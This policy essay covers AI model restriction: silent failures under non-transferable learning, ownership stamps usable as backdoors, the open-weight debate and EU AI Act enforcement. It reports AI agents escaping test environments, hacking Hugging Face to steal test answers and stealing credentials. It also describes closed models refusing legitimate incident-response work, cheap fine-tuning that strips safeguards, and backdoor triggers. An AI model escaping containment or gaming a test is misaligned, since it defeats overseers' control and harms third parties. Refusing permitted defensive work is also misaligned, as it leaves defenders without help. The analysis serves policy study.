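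## Costs of restriction and who decides the limits

Even a restriction that nobody manages to undo has costs, and they often fall on people who never tried to get round it.

### Wrong answers without warning

Non-transferable learning (NTL) makes a model's answers wrong outside its licence, and nothing in the training objective produces a warning when this happens. If a company licenses a chest X-ray classifier only to Hospital A and Hospital B runs a copy, Hospital B gets wrong scores that look like normal ones.

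The restricted models that Wang and colleagues trained were right about 10% of the time on digits, so anyone who checked a few answers would notice the failure. A medical failure can be much harder to notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. An ordinary classifier finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 healthy patients, so 89.5% of its answers are right. A restricted classifier that labels every scan healthy is right 95% of the time. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would think the restricted classifier was better, although it misses all 50 pneumonia cases.

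If a car maker licensed a sign-reading model for Germany only and a driver crossed into Poland, the car might act on a wrong answer before anyone could check it. Wang and colleagues tested only digits and everyday objects, so we can only guess how a real sign reader would fail. In both examples, the harm falls on the wrong people, as when Hospital B's patients get missed diagnoses because its managers broke the licence.

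Customers who obey the licence are also at risk. Some of the NTL models work only on images that carry an authorization stamp. One correctly classified 98.9% of digits from envelopes when the images carried the stamp and 6.6% when they didn't. If a software update at Hospital A stopped adding the stamp, the hospital's licensed classifier would fail with just as little warning.

It would be safer to reject foreign scans with a visible error message. That restriction is easier to remove, but this seems acceptable for a diagnostic tool, because a silent failure could kill a patient, while a pirated classifier that works costs the company a fee.

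### An ownership mark that also works as a backdoor

The secret stamp used to prove ownership under NTL can also serve as a backdoor. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer could plant such a backdoor, release the model publicly, and later add the stamp to images that a victim's system processes.

A buyer probably wouldn't find the backdoor with ordinary tests, because the model does almost as well as a normal one on images without the stamp. The methods that failed to erase the owner's evidence would presumably fail to erase a saboteur's trigger too. But the stamp changes pixels in an image file, so the attacker would need a way to alter those files. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a pattern printed on a real object would work.

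NTL can also hinder legitimate changes to a model. Hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data can adapt a model to their own scans without access to the original data. Wang and colleagues call NTL a type of attack on such adaptation methods, though it doesn't always defeat them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Restricting dangerous knowledge also restricts the people who defend against its misuse. The clearest example so far is a July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done.

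Its staff first tried leading closed models. The investigation required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within their own systems. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

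Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own closed models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking skills with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Other closed models, however, refused to help Hugging Face.

The closed models were probably capable of helping, so their developers could have solved the problem by deciding in advance whom to trust. The case therefore does not show that defenders need open weights. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Such a programme would have been of little use if developers had filtered hacking out of the pretraining data.

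Trusted access only partly solves the problem, because a company has to apply before it needs help and still has to send its credentials and attack logs to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, which is reasonable for a company that can afford the hardware. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

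### When the motives conflict

A developer that wants to protect its model as property has an incentive to hide the model's weights and reasoning, but safety researchers often need both. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on alignment and on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, which a paid service doesn't provide. Outsiders who want to study a closed model therefore need its owner's consent. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to assess how its models had behaved. That is better than an internal review alone, but OpenAI still chose the reviewers.

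Ownership stamps create a similar conflict, because the owner wants to keep a hidden trigger secret while a safety auditor wants to know that the model has none. Unless the owner reveals the stamp, an auditor who finds a trigger can't tell whether it proves ownership or is there for sabotage.

Protecting users' privacy conflicts with both protecting intellectual property and preventing misuse. Anthropic caught distillers by comparing payments, timing and prompts across accounts, which means examining data about honest customers too. The same oversight helps it find people who seek help with weapons. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover the biological cases partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees. An open-weight model can run on a user's own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. This lets a hospital keep patients' records in the building, but it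 also lets a criminal keep a plan hidden, and no change to the model's weights can give this privacy only to the hospital.

### The case for open weights

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies defended open models in Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting such models. The number of signatories grew from 77 in late July, according to PPC Land, to 235 by August 2, according to Willison, including OpenAI, which signed late.

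Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a company or university build on an advanced model without training one, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that a developer can't control weights after release, but oppose prohibition.

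The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works for accidental flaws but works badly for misuse, because a software patch protects the person who installs it, while someone who wants an unrestricted model can keep the old version. Even honest users may not update. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model helps only if developers who build on the model adopt the fix.

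In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access may move risk to where nobody can see it. He cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs. For most other countries, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company doesn't control. He expects that users without a supervised alternative will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation.

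Gomes's evidence for this displacement is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures whether restricting open weights would raise or lower total harm. He would rather build safeguards into the chips that run the models. He accepts that older hardware without such safeguards is a problem, and such a system would probably need international agreement.

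### Replies to the case

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He agreed with much of the economic argument but disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

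His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. By contrast, a company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it. The Hugging Face case therefore supports the letter's argument about cybersecurity but is little evidence about pandemics, and a single policy for all open-weight models would probably be wrong for one of the two.

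Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The companies in this debate also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their best models closed.

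Some proposals between these positions tie openness to a model's measured risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiered release, in which a developer publishes weights only if it has credible evidence that it can reduce the risks. They grant that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that waiting for it could be a serious mistake.

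Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. This is more surprising from them, because Z.ai, which made the model that Hugging Face used, helped write their framework. They say that developers of open models should act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of closed ones, since they can't monitor users or withdraw access later. They apply this only to models near the frontier. The largest open models need so much computing power that, in their view, the added risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. That should reassure people who worry about lone amateurs, though it will remain true for less time if computing keeps getting cheaper.

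### How the EU AI Act divides the problem

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed attempt to set such limits by law. It has separate rules for forbidden practices, systems intended for risky uses, and general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

| What the rules depend on | Main articles | Position in early December 2026 |
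|---|---|---|
| A forbidden practice | 5 | In force; a ban on AI for sexual images made without consent began on December 2, 2026 |
| A high-risk intended purpose | 6 and 9 | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products |
| A model's generality | 53 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Generality with systemic risk | 51 and 55 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

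Article 5 bans uses that lawmakers consider wrong, no matter who is responsible. It already forbade systems that infer a person's sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face. The new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

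For high-risk systems, most duties depend on the intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. The chest X-ray classifier would probably qualify, because diagnostic software is generally a medical device and the Act usually treats such devices as high-risk. Its maker can limit the intended purpose to Hospital A's scans without changing the weights. But Article 9 also requires providers to assess foreseeable misuse, so a company that knows another hospital might run a copy would have to consider how silent failure would affect patients there. The company has until August 2, 2028, to prepare, which is the new date for systems in regulated products according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

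A chatbot has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates the general-purpose model behind it. The Act defines such a model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and so comes close to regulating generalization itself. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

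Systemic risk means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, the Act presumes it when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

$$6\times10^{11}\times1.7\times10^{13}\approx1.0\times10^{25}$$

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) also requires providers above the threshold to test their models, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The Act makes providers responsible for the risks but largely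 lets them choose how to reduce them, for example by filtering data, training refusals or limiting access.

A threshold based on training compute is a poor way to catch dangerous modifications. Gomes explains that a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples for less than $0.20 compromised a model's safeguards. Even the longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took only about a millionth of $10^{25}$ calculations. This matters less for the largest models, whose original providers are supposed to consider versions without safeguards in their risk assessments, but smaller open models can escape both the threshold and this assessment.

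### What enforcement looks like so far

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The power to request access could ease the conflict between secrecy and outside testing, because the office doesn't have to wait for a provider to invite it. The office says it will continue to rely first on technical discussions with providers.

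The first serious test may come from the break-in at Hugging Face. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, so the outcome may depend on whether the Commission can treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

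UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports a think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. It is too early to judge the law after one day, but a ban without a regulator won't deter many website owners.

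### Leaving the choice to developers or licences

Without such a law, the developer decides. This has advantages, because the developer knows the model best, can change the data before training starts and can act within days. But Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The careful company then loses customers while the public gets little protection. Requiring safety tests of every developer would reduce this competitive pressure, and that is the best argument for Amodei's proposal, even for people who distrust his motives.

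Licences also let the developer decide the limits, and they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

A law can protect people who never agreed to anything, such as a woman in a fake nude image or a patient at Hospital B. The people affected can complain to a regulator or, under the new ban, sue. Elected lawmakers can also weigh the interests of vaccine researchers against those of the public, which a company has little authority to do.

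The law is weakest after an open-weight model is released. A recall would end access to a model on OpenAI's servers, but it would remove only the official copy of a downloadable model, leaving the copies people had already downloaded. Regulators who want to limit such a model have to act before its release, when they depend largely on the developer's own tests.
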